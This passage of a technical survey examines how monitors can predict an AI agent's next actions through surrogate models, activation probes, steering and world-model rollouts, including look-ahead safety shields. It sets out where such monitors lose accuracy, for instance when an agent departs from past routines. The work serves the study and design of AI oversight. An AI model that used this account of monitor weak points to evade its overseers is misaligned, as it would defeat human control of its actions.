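Formatting errors explain part of the gap on TaskBench between the untrained model's 25.0% and the trained surrogate's 75.2%, so the whole gap can't be credited to the surrogate learning this particular agent's habits. Only 64% of the untrained model's outputs followed the required format, and the other 36% were bound to be wrong. Even if those had been correctly formatted and as accurate as the rest, the untrained model would have scored about 39%.

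Xu and colleagues also trained a surrogate on the benchmark's correct answers instead of the agent's actions. On TaskBench, its predictions matched the agent's actions 69.9% of the time, so learning the format and the task accounts for most of the improvement. Training on the agent's own actions added only 5.3 points. On BFCL it added 16.2 points, raising the match rate from 50.5% to 66.7%. The surrogate trained on correct answers often predicted the end of a turn when the agent went on to call another tool, and it matched only 22% of the agent's tool calls. The two training sets contained different histories, so the agent's habits may not explain the whole difference.

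A surrogate that learns correct behaviour will predict the agent best when the agent acts correctly. Exploration often means departing from the best-known action, so records of the agent's real choices should be more useful to a monitor than good solutions. The records must also come from similar tasks. When Xu and colleagues tested each surrogate on the other benchmarks, most did about as well as the untrained model. The best transfer, from OpenAGI to TaskBench, scored 29.6%, compared with 25.3% for the untrained model.

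### When the agent tries something new

An in-context learner's weights don't change, so the same function maps its history to a distribution over actions even as its behaviour changes. A surrogate learns this function from a limited set of histories, and would stay accurate on new ones only if it had learned the function completely. Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between input and output doesn't. Retraining the agent changes that relation, so the surrogate then needs new examples even for familiar histories.

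Ordinary test scores can hide the problem. Suppose arm A was the better arm in nearly all of an agent's past tasks, and late in those runs the agent chose A 90% of the time. A surrogate that always predicts A is 90% accurate on held-out runs of the same kind. In a new task where B gives higher rewards, the agent learns from its rewards to choose B 90% of the time, and the surrogate's accuracy falls to 10% even though neither model has changed.

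None of these studies reports accuracy on the exploratory actions of an in-context learner. The nearest evidence is a comparison on OpenAGI between 40 test tasks whose action sequences also occurred in training and 23 whose sequences didn't. The trained surrogate's agreement was 82.2% on the familiar sequences and 64.5% on the new ones. The agent's model with reasoning off scored 76.6% and 76.4%, so the new tasks were not harder to predict in general. The surrogate's overall score therefore depends on the share f of decisions that come from tasks with new sequences:

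accuracy = (1 − f) · 82.2% + f · 64.5%.

In the test, f was about 0.41, which gives the 75.0% in the table. f rises when an agent leaves its old routines. The agent's randomness explains little of the loss, because a rerun with reasoning matched 96.2% of the decisions on the new sequences.

More training on the same examples didn't improve agreement on new sequences. By the seventh pass through the data, agreement had risen to 86.4% on familiar sequences but fallen to 63.2% on new ones. A surrogate trained on a quarter of the examples scored 66.7% on new sequences, slightly better than the 64.5% of the standard version trained on all of them. The new-sequence group had only 23 tasks, so small differences mean little, but the extra training seems mainly to have helped the surrogate remember sequences.

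The surrogate scored 75.2% on TaskBench even though none of the test sequences occurred in training. But the agent's own model with reasoning off scored 84.8% there, which suggests that TaskBench decisions are easier to predict. The surrogate trailed that model by 9.6 points on TaskBench and by 11.9 points on OpenAGI's new sequences, but beat it by 5.6 points on OpenAGI's familiar ones. On these planning tasks, a monitor that can run the agent's model without reasoning would therefore predict unfamiliar sequences better with that model than with the surrogate.

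Both benchmarks are also weak tests of in-context learning, because the agent writes a plan from a history that contains its earlier steps but no rewards or observations that could change its later ones. The agent does receive the results of its actions on τ²-bench and BFCL, but Xu and colleagues don't break down the scores on those benchmarks by novelty.

Small departures from recorded runs can also reduce a surrogate's accuracy. On TaskBench, the surrogate matched 75.2% of decisions in recorded runs, but its first prediction was right in only 66% of rounds in live use. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to live runs drifting from the recorded ones, which gave the surrogate histories in an unfamiliar form. The drift came mostly from numerical differences in how the server processed the agent's requests. An agent that deliberately tries a new approach could drift much further.

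Predictions were less accurate on longer tasks or at later steps in some tests but not all. In Xu and colleagues' live runs, the surrogate predicted up to three actions ahead on TaskBench. It got an average of 1.3 to 1.5 right before its first error on tasks of up to six steps, but only 0.8 on longer tasks. On τ²-bench, where it predicted two actions ahead, task length made little difference. On WebArena, Li and colleagues' predictor with memory was 56% accurate at the first predicted step, and its accuracy dropped by the third, as the agent moved from general navigation to particular items on the page. Later steps are not necessarily more exploratory, so these figures don't measure accuracy on new actions.

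Failed runs may better indicate how well a predictor handles exploration. Without memory, Li and colleagues' predictor was right 26.7% of the time on successful HotpotQA runs and 12.7% on failed ones, and they suggest that failing agents search in a more exploratory or erratic way. But failed runs probably also involve harder questions, and successful agents may explore too. Memory still improved accuracy on failed runs, by 5.8 points on HotpotQA (compared with 7.9 on successful runs) and 9.2 points on τ²-bench (compared with 6.3).

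Retraining the surrogate more often would not solve the problem for an agent that changes during a single task. Xu and colleagues update the weights after every 10 or 25 tasks, and Li and colleagues update the memory after each completed task. Within a task, the predictor can detect a change in the agent only from the current history. The rule against repeated errors could even make predictions worse, because it may forbid a prediction that becomes correct when the agent abandons an old habit.

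Training the surrogate on complete learning histories, including early mistakes and changes of approach, should help more than adding routine runs. In Algorithm Distillation, a transformer trained on such histories still learned when the rewarded arms were reversed, which gives some reason for optimism. But Laskin and colleagues measured the transformer's rewards, not how well it predicted another agent's actions. An operator could test a surrogate directly with a similar reversal by training it on runs in which one set of actions usually gives the highest reward, moving the agent to tasks that reward a different set, and scoring the predictions separately at the steps where the agent first departs from its old choice.

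## Reading value and uncertainty from internal activations

A surrogate has to infer from logs how an agent turns its history into a choice, but a monitor with access to the agent's network can observe the computation directly. As the network processes the history, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. These activations exist before the agent writes its action. If they contain the agent's estimate of each option's value and its uncertainty about that estimate, a monitor could use them to work out what the agent is likely to try next.

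### Training and testing a probe

To train a probe, researchers run the network on many histories and save the activation h at one layer and one token. They pair each saved activation with the quantity they want to read, then fit a small model that predicts this quantity from h. The network's own weights stay fixed. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent will call a tool, the usual choice is logistic regression:

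p = σ(w·h + b).

Here w and b are the fitted weights, and σ converts any number to a probability. Researchers often use ridge regression for numerical quantities such as value.

A probe can fit its training data even when the activations don't encode what it is trained to predict. When Guiomar and colleagues probed gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, each activation had 2,880 numbers, but the 50 games in each condition contained at most 800 choices. An unrestricted linear probe with more inputs than examples can usually reproduce any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore score probes on data they didn't use for fitting. For in-context learners, they should hold out whole tasks, because steps from the same task share rewards and often a favourite arm.

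The probe also has to beat a baseline that sees only the history. The network computes its activations from the prompt, so a probe can often recover facts that are already obvious from the log. For example, a monitor can calculate arm A's average reward of 0.667 by dividing 8 successes by 12 pulls, so reading that value from the activations doesn't show that the probe is useful. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averaged a model's activations over two or three example requests for each tool, then matched new requests to the closest average. On BFCL, a separate text encoder that saw only the request identified the needed tool about as accurately as this method. In a test with ten similar tools, the encoder was right 75% of the time, and matching activations was right 43% to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

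The same problem arises in *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies when a model chooses to intervene. A probe predicted which of five kinds of situation the model faced. Its balanced accuracy (the average over the five kinds) was 50.6% before the model began to reason and 33.5% by the end of the reasoning. The early signal mostly came from the content of the input, so it was not evidence of an early decision.

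A quantity may also be readable but play no part in the choice. Wu and colleagues found the needed tool in the activations of Gemma and Llama models without instruction training, although these models were poor at writing the call. Researchers test for this by steering, which means adding a vector v to the activation,

h ← h + αv,

and checking whether the action changes. Wu and colleagues used the difference between two tools' average activations as v. Across eight models, this switched the call to the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of tool pairs, while random vectors of the same length switched at most 3 of 210.

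Wu and colleagues tested whether steering does more than raise the output score of the new tool's name by building a second vector that only raised that score. The second vector worked at least as well as the original at the last layer, but it switched fewer calls in the middle layers of the three models they studied closely. Part of the tool choice therefore exists before the output stage.

### Why value alone doesn't give the next action

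Even a perfect value probe leaves most exploratory actions undetermined. A bandit agent's next action can be written as

a_{t+1} = g(Q_1, …, Q_K; S_1, …, S_K; ξ),

where Q_k is its value estimate for arm k, S_k is its uncertainty about that estimate, g is the rule that combines them, and ξ is the random draw. In the running example, greedy choice, UCB1 and Thompson sampling start from the same two averages but pick B with different probabilities. Thompson sampling's probability also changes with the amount of data behind those averages.

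Softmax probabilities depend only on the values and the temperature. For other rules, the monitor must also read the uncertainty for each arm and learn g from the agent's past choices. It can fit g as it would fit a strategy model, but with probed beliefs instead of beliefs calculated from the log. This could fix a weakness in Zhang and colleagues' strategy models, which relied on assumptions about how each agent's beliefs change. No probe can read the random draw ξ, because it happens after the network computes the probabilities.

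The readings also have to be precise when two actions have close scores. After two more failures on B, UCB1 scores B at 1.43 and A at 1.35. If a probe reads B's value 0.1 too low, the monitor will predict a return to A one step too early. The same error would not have changed the prediction in the original example, where B's score was much higher than A's.

Many probes target a state value V(s), the total future reward expected from the current state, instead of a separate value for each action. This single number can't rank the available actions. To rank them, the monitor would also need the state each action leads to and the agent's value for that state.

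### What a navigating transformer stores in its memory

The agent may use a quantity other than value. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained small Decision-Pretrained Transformers to reach hidden rewards in a 5 × 5 grid and in a branching maze, where the agent could stay, go back to the parent junction or take either branch. The test maze had seven levels and 127 positions. Every task used new random codes for the positions, so the network couldn't recognise a place from training.

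The network received a record of a random walk through the new environment, followed by its current position, and had to choose the best action. In the grid, it came close to the maximum return once the record included a single visit to the reward. In over 60% of tests designed to allow shortcuts, it also took them through positions it had never visited, compared with 2% by chance.

Fang and Rajan first looked for signs of model-free reinforcement learning, which stores learned values and acts on them. They trained linear probes on the activation for the current position and tested them on held-out environments. The target was

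V(s) = γ^d,

where d is the number of steps to the reward and γ is the discount. In the grid, the average error at γ = 0.8 was only 0.04, which seems like strong evidence of a value function. But the probes did even better when d was the straight-line distance, which is the wrong measure for an agent that can't move diagonally. From a position three squares across and three squares up from the reward, the agent needs six steps, so the true value is 0.26. The straight-line distance is 4.24, which gives 0.39. The probes were therefore probably picking up the grid's geometry, from which they could approximate value.

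In the maze, the probes recovered value reliably only within two or three steps of the reward. The fit was good at γ = 0.4, but at that discount the value falls to 0.06 three steps from the reward, so it provides almost no guidance farther away.

Fang and Rajan then tested for model-based planning, in which an agent works out a route through the states between its position and the goal. They measured how strongly each remembered step influenced the choice, and blocked the network's access to selected steps. Steps near the current position and the goal had the most influence. Blocking the steps in between did not change the decision, so the network was not tracing a route when it chose. They concluded that its strategy was neither standard model-free nor standard model-based learning.

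The network did much of the computation earlier, while processing the record. A transformer keeps an activation, called a memory token, for every remembered step, and later layers can add results to it. In the grid, the memory tokens came to contain each position's coordinates and its direction to the goal. The network appears to compute the angle from its current position to the goal and move in that direction.

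In the maze, going back to the parent is the right move almost everywhere. A branch is the best action at only six positions, all on the path from the root to the reward. The network marked the memory tokens on this path, and a linear probe could read these marks. At the final layer, limiting the network to memories that involved its current position and lay on the path did not affect its choice of action, but limiting it to memories off the path made the choice worse.

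A monitor that probed only for value would therefore miss the most useful information for predicting this agent's turns. A monitor could even read the marks early, because the contents of the memory tokens are the same wherever the agent is standing. Fang and Rajan placed the current position at the end of the input and prevented the memory tokens from drawing on it. Such a forecast would need careful scoring, because always predicting "go to the parent" would match the best action at about 95% of positions.

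These experiments concern exploitation more than exploration, because a fixed random walk collected all the data. In the test closest to exploration, Fang and Rajan removed the rewards from the record, and the maze network then usually moved towards the parent node, except at the root. If the network had to collect its own data, this behaviour would tend to take it away from the rewards, which are all at the far ends of the branches. A forecaster could predict this behaviour from the log without a probe.

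### A signal of being on the right track

Language models appear to contain a more general kind of value signal. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that reflects whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. They built this direction from 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 acted as the player, and the researchers recorded Qwen's activations on the resulting text.

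To compute the value axis, they used the first paragraph after the player had discovered the criterion. For each conversation, they subtracted the average activation before the words that satisfied the criterion from the average after them. For example, if the criterion was to include a dash, they compared the words after the dash with the words before it. The value axis is the average of these differences across conversations. A passage's score is the average cosine similarity between its activations and this axis.

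On 25 held-out criteria, the axis separated words before success from words after it with an AUROC above 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. This test alone can't rule out simpler explanations, because the words after success also come later in the paragraph. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the axis may include features specific to how they built it.

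The tests in other domains are better evidence. On 455 competition mathematics problems, the axis score just before the model judged its own answer distinguished confident from unconfident judgments with an AUROC above 0.75. Solutions containing words such as "Wait" or "Actually" had lower scores than those without, even at the same length, and the score fell sharply just before those words. Correct code also scored higher on average than versions with bugs or shuffled lines.

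Steering experiments supported a causal role for the value axis. Pushing the activations towards high value made the model backtrack less and write shorter code with fewer comments, and pushing them towards low value did the opposite. High-value steering also made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether its solution was correct and less likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it was incorrect, so the axis doesn't simply make the word "yes" more likely.

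Backtracking is probably the closest thing in a chain of thought to abandoning a favourite arm. A falling score could warn a monitor that the model is about to change its approach. But the result is an average over many solutions, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how often a fall in the score within a single solution is followed by a change. The score also doesn't indicate which new approach the model will try.

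The axis poorly predicts which option the model will pick. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to always choose a particular word from a list of four or five. They placed each option in the model's response and measured its score on the axis. Predicting the highest-scoring word would have identified the preferred word in only 36.2% of trials, up from 21% before training. Raising an option's value in the user's message also didn't make the model choose it more often, which suggests that the axis reflects confidence in the model's own current course rather than the appeal of each alternative.

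Training can also change the score for reasons unrelated to the task. When Jiang and colleagues told these models to use their preferred word in function and variable names, the models wrote fewer comments, as they did under high-value steering. A monitor could mistake this confidence for a sign that the agent had found a good solution and would stop exploring.

### Uncertainty and exploration inside language models

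Language models appear to represent some of the quantities used in reinforcement learning. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), by Demircan and colleagues, studied Llama 3 70B as it learned tasks from its prompt. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Some of these features resembled action values and temporal difference (TD) errors, and changing them altered the model's behaviour in predictable ways. Also in 2024, Rahn and colleagues steered the entropy of an agent's action choices.

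Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, looked for uncertainty itself. Their task was the game Little Alchemy 2, in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. They defined the uncertainty of element e as

U_e = √( ln T / (t_e + 1) ),

where T is the number of trials so far and t_e is how often the player has used the element. After 100 trials, an unused element has an uncertainty of 2.15, and one used nine times has 0.68. They also measured empowerment, which is high for elements that open up many further combinations. "Human" leads to 83 new elements, for example, while "alien" leads to one.

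In Llama 3.1 70B, the feature that correlated most strongly with uncertainty (0.73) was in layer 2 of 80, and the one that correlated most strongly with empowerment (0.55) was in layer 72. The feature most predictive of the model's choices was in layer 1. Pan and colleagues suggest that the model may choose before it has processed empowerment, which would explain why its choices depended mostly on uncertainty.

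This timing argument is weak because the 70 or so layers after the early choice signal can still change the action. The uncertainty result also lacks the most important baseline for a monitor, which is calculating U_e directly from the log. U_e depends only on counts, so that calculation is exact, whereas a correlation of 0.73 accounts for about 53% of the variation in U_e. The early-layer signal may reflect only how often a word appears in the prompt.

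Switching off the empowerment feature reduced the model's already slight use of empowerment, as expected if the feature contributes to the model's choices. Switching off the uncertainty feature made most of the model's moves invalid, so the model may need this feature to follow the game at all. The result therefore can't show whether the feature controls exploration in particular.

An agent can also rarely explore even when uncertainty can be read from its activations. As *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) explains, a language model samples its next token using only the last layer's activation. Uncertainty in earlier layers affects the sample only if later layers pass it on. Reinforcement learning can narrow the final distribution while considerable uncertainty remains in the middle of the network. A monitor that treated this uncertainty as a sign of exploration would predict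 more exploration than occurs.

More recently, Guiomar and colleagues probed gpt-oss-20b on their four-button game, which is similar to a bandit task. They had the model play at low and high reasoning effort and averaged its activations over the last five tokens of each reasoning trace. In both conditions, linear probes on these averages explained more than 80% of the variation in the next choice on held-out data (R² > 0.8).

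Those five tokens come at the end of the reasoning, when the text may already name the chosen button. The best results were in the early-to-middle layers, with layer 1 close to the peak, and activations in such early layers are still close to the words themselves. A simple program that reads the last few words might do just as well, so this score doesn't show that the choice can be predicted before the text reveals it.

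Probes trained at one level of reasoning effort had an R² near zero when tested at the other. An operator who changes this setting would therefore have to retrain the probe, even though the model's weights don't change. Longer histories might cause a similar problem for an in-context learner, but this experiment didn't test that.

In one example game, Guiomar and colleagues compared the activations with the beliefs of a fitted strategy model. Around round 11, the evidence shifted from favoring button C to favoring button A. At high effort, the activations moved away from the pattern typical of choosing C in round 12 and settled near the pattern for A from round 14. At low effort, they stayed near the pattern for C throughout. This matches the strategy model's prediction that the low-effort agent would keep relying on early evidence. But it is a correlation in a single game, and the researchers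 did not intervene on the activations.

### Agents with an explicit belief

Designers can build an agent that receives its beliefs as a separate input, rather than searching for them in a finished network. In *Heuristic Transformer* (AAMAS 2026), Dippel, Peng and Lisitsa do this to improve performance. They first train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a small set of random variables. It uses past transitions to infer a short vector that represents the agent's beliefs about the rewards in the current task. They then train a transformer to predict the best action from this vector, the history and the current state. In a new task, new experience updates the beliefs while all the weights stay fixed.

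The agent learned faster than a Decision-Pretrained Transformer in grid navigation and a three-dimensional visual task, including when the environment sometimes diverted its movements. Its best version also did better on average in simulated robot control, scoring 3,565 against 3,099 on a walking task, though each score had a margin of ±433.

This design gives a monitor a fixed place to read the agent's belief, but the belief is a list of unlabeled learned numbers that the monitor would have to convert into predicted rewards. A variational autoencoder normally has a decoder that can do this, and repeated samples from the belief should show how uncertain each prediction is. Dippel and colleagues did not test whether these readings help forecast the agent's actions.

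The transformer also receives the raw history, so it may compute its own estimate from that and not use the belief. An operator can check this more easily than with an ordinary network, by swapping in a belief from another task while keeping the history the same. If the action probabilities hardly change, the belief is of little use for predicting the agent's actions. The belief also covers only rewards, so a monitor reading it would miss an important uncertainty if the agent were unsure how its actions change the environment.

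### What a probe adds to the output distribution

A monitor that can read activations can usually also read the network's output probabilities. For an agent that chooses its action in a single forward pass, those probabilities are the best possible forecast. *OLIVIA* (2026) points out that a language model scores each candidate action as

score(a) = w_a · h,

where h is the last layer's activation and w_a is a fixed vector for that action. The output layer is therefore already a linear probe for the next action, and no additional probe can beat it.

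Four of the tools in Wu and colleagues' main test have names that begin with "get", so the probability of the first token can't distinguish them. The monitor can still calculate the exact probability of each name by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens.

For single-pass agents, a probe is more useful for explaining a choice than for predicting it. Suppose two Thompson samplers are each equally likely to pick either of two arms. One has never tried either arm, and the other has seen 50 successes and 50 failures on each. If the next pull of arm A succeeds, the probability of picking A again rises to 67% for the inexperienced agent but only to about 53% for the experienced one. A probe for uncertainty could distinguish the two agents before that result arrives. The monitor could also find the difference by adding each possible result to the history and rerunning the network,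 so the probe saves computation only when there are many possible results.

Activations may also help predict whether an action will be a mistake. Wu and colleagues found that tool calls were more likely to be wrong when a request was about equally close to two tools' average activations. This measure predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 on four models, and was more accurate than the probability of the first output token on three of them.

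The case for probes is stronger when the agent reasons before acting, because one forward pass then doesn't give its action probabilities. A logistic probe can learn to estimate them directly. Researchers save the activation just before the reasoning starts and label it with the action the agent eventually takes. Because similar activations can lead to different actions, the probe minimises its log loss by predicting how often each action follows. An ideal probe would therefore give the same forecast as running unlimited copies of the agent. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses activations from the pass in which the model reads its prompt, so it needs no extra passes to get them.

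Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes on internal activations to predict whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool. Before the first token of reasoning, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. Accuracy then fell to a low about 5% of the way through the reasoning, so a monitor would do better to read the activations before the reasoning starts than shortly afterwards. Accuracy was nearly perfect by the end, and the prediction made before the reasoning agreed with the final one more than 80% of the time.

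Steering the activations toward or away from calling a tool flipped 11% to 79% of decisions at the highest steering strength with reasoning on, while steering along an unrelated true-or-false direction flipped none. The early signal therefore has some influence on the action. The forecast may still depend partly on the request itself, because one benchmark deliberately includes requests that none of the available tools can handle. A text-only predictor trained on the same decisions would show how much the activations add.

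Predicting whether an agent will call a tool is much easier than predicting an exploratory action, which also requires predicting which tool the agent will call and with what arguments. These experiments used individual requests rather than long histories of actions and rewards. Forcing the agent to write a tool call early produces a complete prediction, although the arguments are often wrong.

A probe for what the agent should do can also fail to predict what it will do. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) therefore trained one probe for whether a model needed a tool and another for whether it actually called one. In nearly every model, the action probe reached a Matthews correlation (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect prediction) of at least 0.4 across most layers and token positions. If calls and non-calls are equally common and the probe makes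 both kinds of error equally often, 0.4 corresponds to 70% accuracy. The signal was strongest in late layers and near the end of the input.

For rare actions, a probe takes far less compute than copies of the agent, because a monitor would have to run hundreds of copies at every step. If an action makes up 1% of an agent's past steps, 10,000 recorded steps contain about 100 examples, and a probe trained on them takes almost no compute to run. But the records come from earlier tasks, so the probe has no label for an action that never appeared in them. A copy of the agent can still produce such an action.

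## Predicting beyond the next action by simulating agent and environment

A forecast of the next action gives a monitor little time, and some actions are harmful only in combination with later ones. Reading a customer database may be routine, but it may be part of a data leak if the agent then emails someone outside the company. To predict the second action before the first has run, the monitor also has to predict what the first will return, because that result becomes part of the history the agent acts on. The monitor therefore needs both a way to query the agent and a world model, which predicts how the environment responds to an action.

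### Two steps of a simulation

The monitor starts with a copy of the real history. It samples an action from the agent, samples a result for that action from the world model, and appends both to the copied history. It then queries the agent again and repeats the cycle for as many steps as it needs. One pass through this procedure is a rollout. Over many rollouts, the share in which the agent takes an action at a given step estimates the probability of that action. For the action after next, the rollouts approximate

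P(A_{t+2} = a | D_t) = Σ_b Σ_r π(b | D_t) · P(r | D_t, b) · π(a | D_t, b, r),

where b is the next action and r its result.

In the running example, arm A has 8 successes in 12 pulls and arm B has 1 in 2. Suppose the agent is a Thompson sampler with uniform priors, and the world model uses the same posteriors, so it predicts success 64.3% of the time for A and 50% for B. With two arms and two possible results, one step can produce only four histories.

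| Next pull and its result | Probability | Chance of B on the pull after that |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 44.8% | 27.2% |
| A fails | 24.9% | 36.0% |
| B succeeds | 15.2% | 44.5% |
| B fails | 15.2% | 16.2% |

The weighted average of the last column is 30.4%, the same as the chance of B on the next pull. This is the martingale property of an exact posterior sampler, so a single later action is no harder to forecast than the next one. A sequence of actions is much harder to forecast. The most likely pair, A then A, has a probability of 48.5%, and the most likely sequence of five, all A, has 17%. If B is the dangerous arm, though, the monitor may only need to predict whether the agent will pull it soon. The agent has a 30% chance of pulling B next and an 83% chance of pulling it at least once in the next five pulls.

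A UCB1 agent's next action is certain, but its later actions are harder to predict. It returns to A on the fourth pull only if B has failed three times. Under uniform priors the chance of that is 1/2 · 3/5 · 2/3 = 20%, so even the best possible prediction of the fourth pull is right only 80% of the time. The world model's estimate of B's success rate also has to be updated after each simulated result. Keeping it at 50% would ignore the evidence from each failure and put the chance of three failures at 12.5%.

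Listing every history quickly becomes impractical. Forecasting the fifth action requires 256 histories with two arms and 160,000 with ten, so the monitor samples histories instead. As with copies of the agent, about 320 runs are enough to estimate a probability near 0.3. At five actions per run, this requires 1,600 queries to the agent and 1,280 to the world model, which takes little compute for a small transformer but a lot for a language model that reasons before every action.

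### Reading a plan or running a simulation

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared simulation with reading an agent's internals. They trained four agents to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. MuZero plans by searching through possible futures in a learned world model, and Thinker learns how to use such a model. DRC has no explicit world model but behaves as if it plans, and IMPALA shows no sign of planning.

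A separate network then predicted each agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. In the baseline condition, the network received the current board and action. In another, it also received the agent's internals, which for MuZero meant the sequence of moves its search had visited most. With 50,000 training examples, adding this plan raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. If errors were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. The plan doesn't fully determine MuZero's later actions, because MuZero searches again at every step and may choose a different move. Hidden activations helped only moderately for DRC and IMPALA.

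In the other condition, Chung and colleagues ran DRC and IMPALA for five steps in a learned world model and gave the predictor the resulting rollout. These predictions were more accurate than those made from MuZero's and Thinker's plans. But Chung and colleagues didn't simulate MuZero or Thinker, partly because these agents plan at every simulated step and would have needed a world model that stayed accurate for twice as long. The comparison therefore involves different agents as well as different methods, and DRC and IMPALA may just be easier to predict with a good simulation.

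Chung and colleagues next made the world model worse in three ways. They shrank it, randomly cancelled a quarter of the agent's moves, or displayed the player up to one step from its true position. Action forecasts based on the planners' internals generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulation. A plan shows what the agent intends even if the model behind it is poor, while a simulated agent reacts to whatever the model produces. In one example, the small model let a box pass through a wall, and in another the player disappeared from the board. An agent that has never encountered such boards may act in ways it never would in a real game.

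The researchers also predicted whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen tile within five moves. The internals of DRC and IMPALA didn't help, probably because the tile had no effect on reward, so the agents could ignore it. Simulation worked very well with an accurate world model, but with the degraded models, neither method was consistently better. This is a reason to use simulation when monitoring for something that doesn't affect the agent's reward, provided that the world model represents it.

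All the agents had finished training and always took their most probable action. The default world model was also deterministic, so a single rollout was enough. An in-context learner that samples its actions would need many rollouts. A Sokoban simulation only has to predict the board correctly, whereas for an in-context learner, predicting the wrong reward is as damaging as predicting the wrong board because the reward changes what the agent does next.

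Later work has mostly studied how the DRC agent plans. Chung and colleagues had left open whether its activations contain a plan or only a convenient summary of the board. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that probes could decode the agent's future behaviour and its effects on the board from the activations. The probes became more accurate when the researchers forced the agent to pause for five steps before acting, which suggests that it uses the pause to refine a plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reverse-engineered much of the mechanism that builds the plan. These results strengthen the case for reading internals, but they concern an agent trained on one game. Researchers don't yet appear to have repeated the comparison between reading internals and simulation on an agent that learns in context.

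### When the simulated history drifts from the real one

A world model makes some errors even when its input is correct. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) points out that from the second step on, the input is wrong as well, because it contains the model's own earlier predictions. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound on the result. If each prediction is off by at most ε, and the real environment multiplies the difference between two states by at most L at every step, then after k steps the error is at most

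ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

With ε = 0.01 and five steps, the bound is 0.05 for L = 1 and 0.31 for L = 2.

This bound assumes that the simulation and reality share the same fixed sequence of actions, but an in-context learner chooses its actions in response to results. Suppose B fails three times in reality, but the simulation turns one of those failures into a success. The real UCB1 agent returns to A while the simulated one stays with B, so their histories then differ in actions as well as results. The 2019 paper avoids feeding predictions back into the model by training it to predict the outcome of a whole sequence of actions at once. That doesn't help a forecaster who needs the intermediate results to predict the agent's actions.

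Using the agent's own network as the world model is also risky, because the martingale failures described earlier show that a network's continuations can systematically shift its action probabilities.

The closest tests of the full procedure put language-model agents inside a learned text environment. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small language models to predict an environment's next response. They ran agents in this simulated environment, replayed the agents' actions in the real one, and divided the success rate of the replays by the agents' normal success rate. The average ratio was 0.91 to 0.96 in three environments with clear rules, but 0.67 in WebShop, a simulated online shop with an open-ended catalogue.

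The world model predicted 79% of WebShop's responses word for word. If a ten-step run could succeed only when every response was exact, about 9% of runs would succeed, so many of the errors must have been harmless. The harmful ones came mainly from search results, which the model had to invent. When Li, Wang and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%. A monitor can do the same by discarding its simulated results and restarting from the real one whenever one arrives.

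Exploration is especially hard for these models to simulate because it produces actions that are rare in the training data. In a simulated science laboratory, a world model trained only on GPT-4o's runs gave a ratio of 0.49 for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent whose actions often didn't suit the task. Training on the same number of runs from four different agents raised the ratio to 0.81. GPT-4o-mini completed only about 13% of the real tasks, so both figures depend on few successes. Still, to simulate an exploring agent, an operator should train the world model on runs that include mistakes and dead ends.

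A forecaster doesn't need the simulated text to be correct, only to lead the agent to the same action. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, define a good world model in this way. If s is the real response and ŝ the predicted one, they require

π(· | h, ŝ) = π(· | h, s),

where h is the history before the response. Ordinary measures of text similarity can get this backwards. Deleting the product that the agent was about to click left a shop page with a similarity score of 0.974, while deleting irrelevant products lowered the score to 0.859. Huang and colleagues instead measured how much a change to the page altered the probability that a fixed language model gave to the recorded next action. On a scale where higher is better, this measure scored the first deletion 0.100 and the second 0.763.

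They then trained world models to keep that probability unchanged. For Qwen3-8B in WebShop, the share of real successes that also succeeded on replay rose from 34.5% (10 of 29 tasks) to 48.3% (14 of 29). For GPT-5, it rose only from 73% to 74%. Success in simulation was sometimes misleading. In a text adventure game, Qwen3-32B completed every task inside the original world model, but only 49% of those action sequences worked in the real game, where the agent normally completed 97% of its tasks.

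These success rates are only indirect evidence about forecasting. Different sequences of actions can complete the same task, so a successful replay doesn't show that the simulation predicted what the agent would have done. A monitor's developer would need to compare the simulated and real actions step by step.

### Shields that look several steps ahead

Some safety systems, called look-ahead shields, already roll a policy forward in a learned world model to estimate whether the agent will break a rule within the next n steps, rather than checking only the proposed action. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) samples many futures under the agent's current policy and counts the share that stay safe. If the share is high enough, the agent takes its proposed action. Otherwise, a backup policy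 trained to avoid violations chooses the action.

They tested this on simulated robots that steer towards goals from camera images. During a million frames of training on one task, the version with the fewest violations averaged 9,354, compared with 24,996 for a similar agent without the shield. It collected slightly less reward (17.3 against 19.2). The two agents were trained with different penalties for unsafe behaviour, so look-ahead may not account for the whole reduction in violations.

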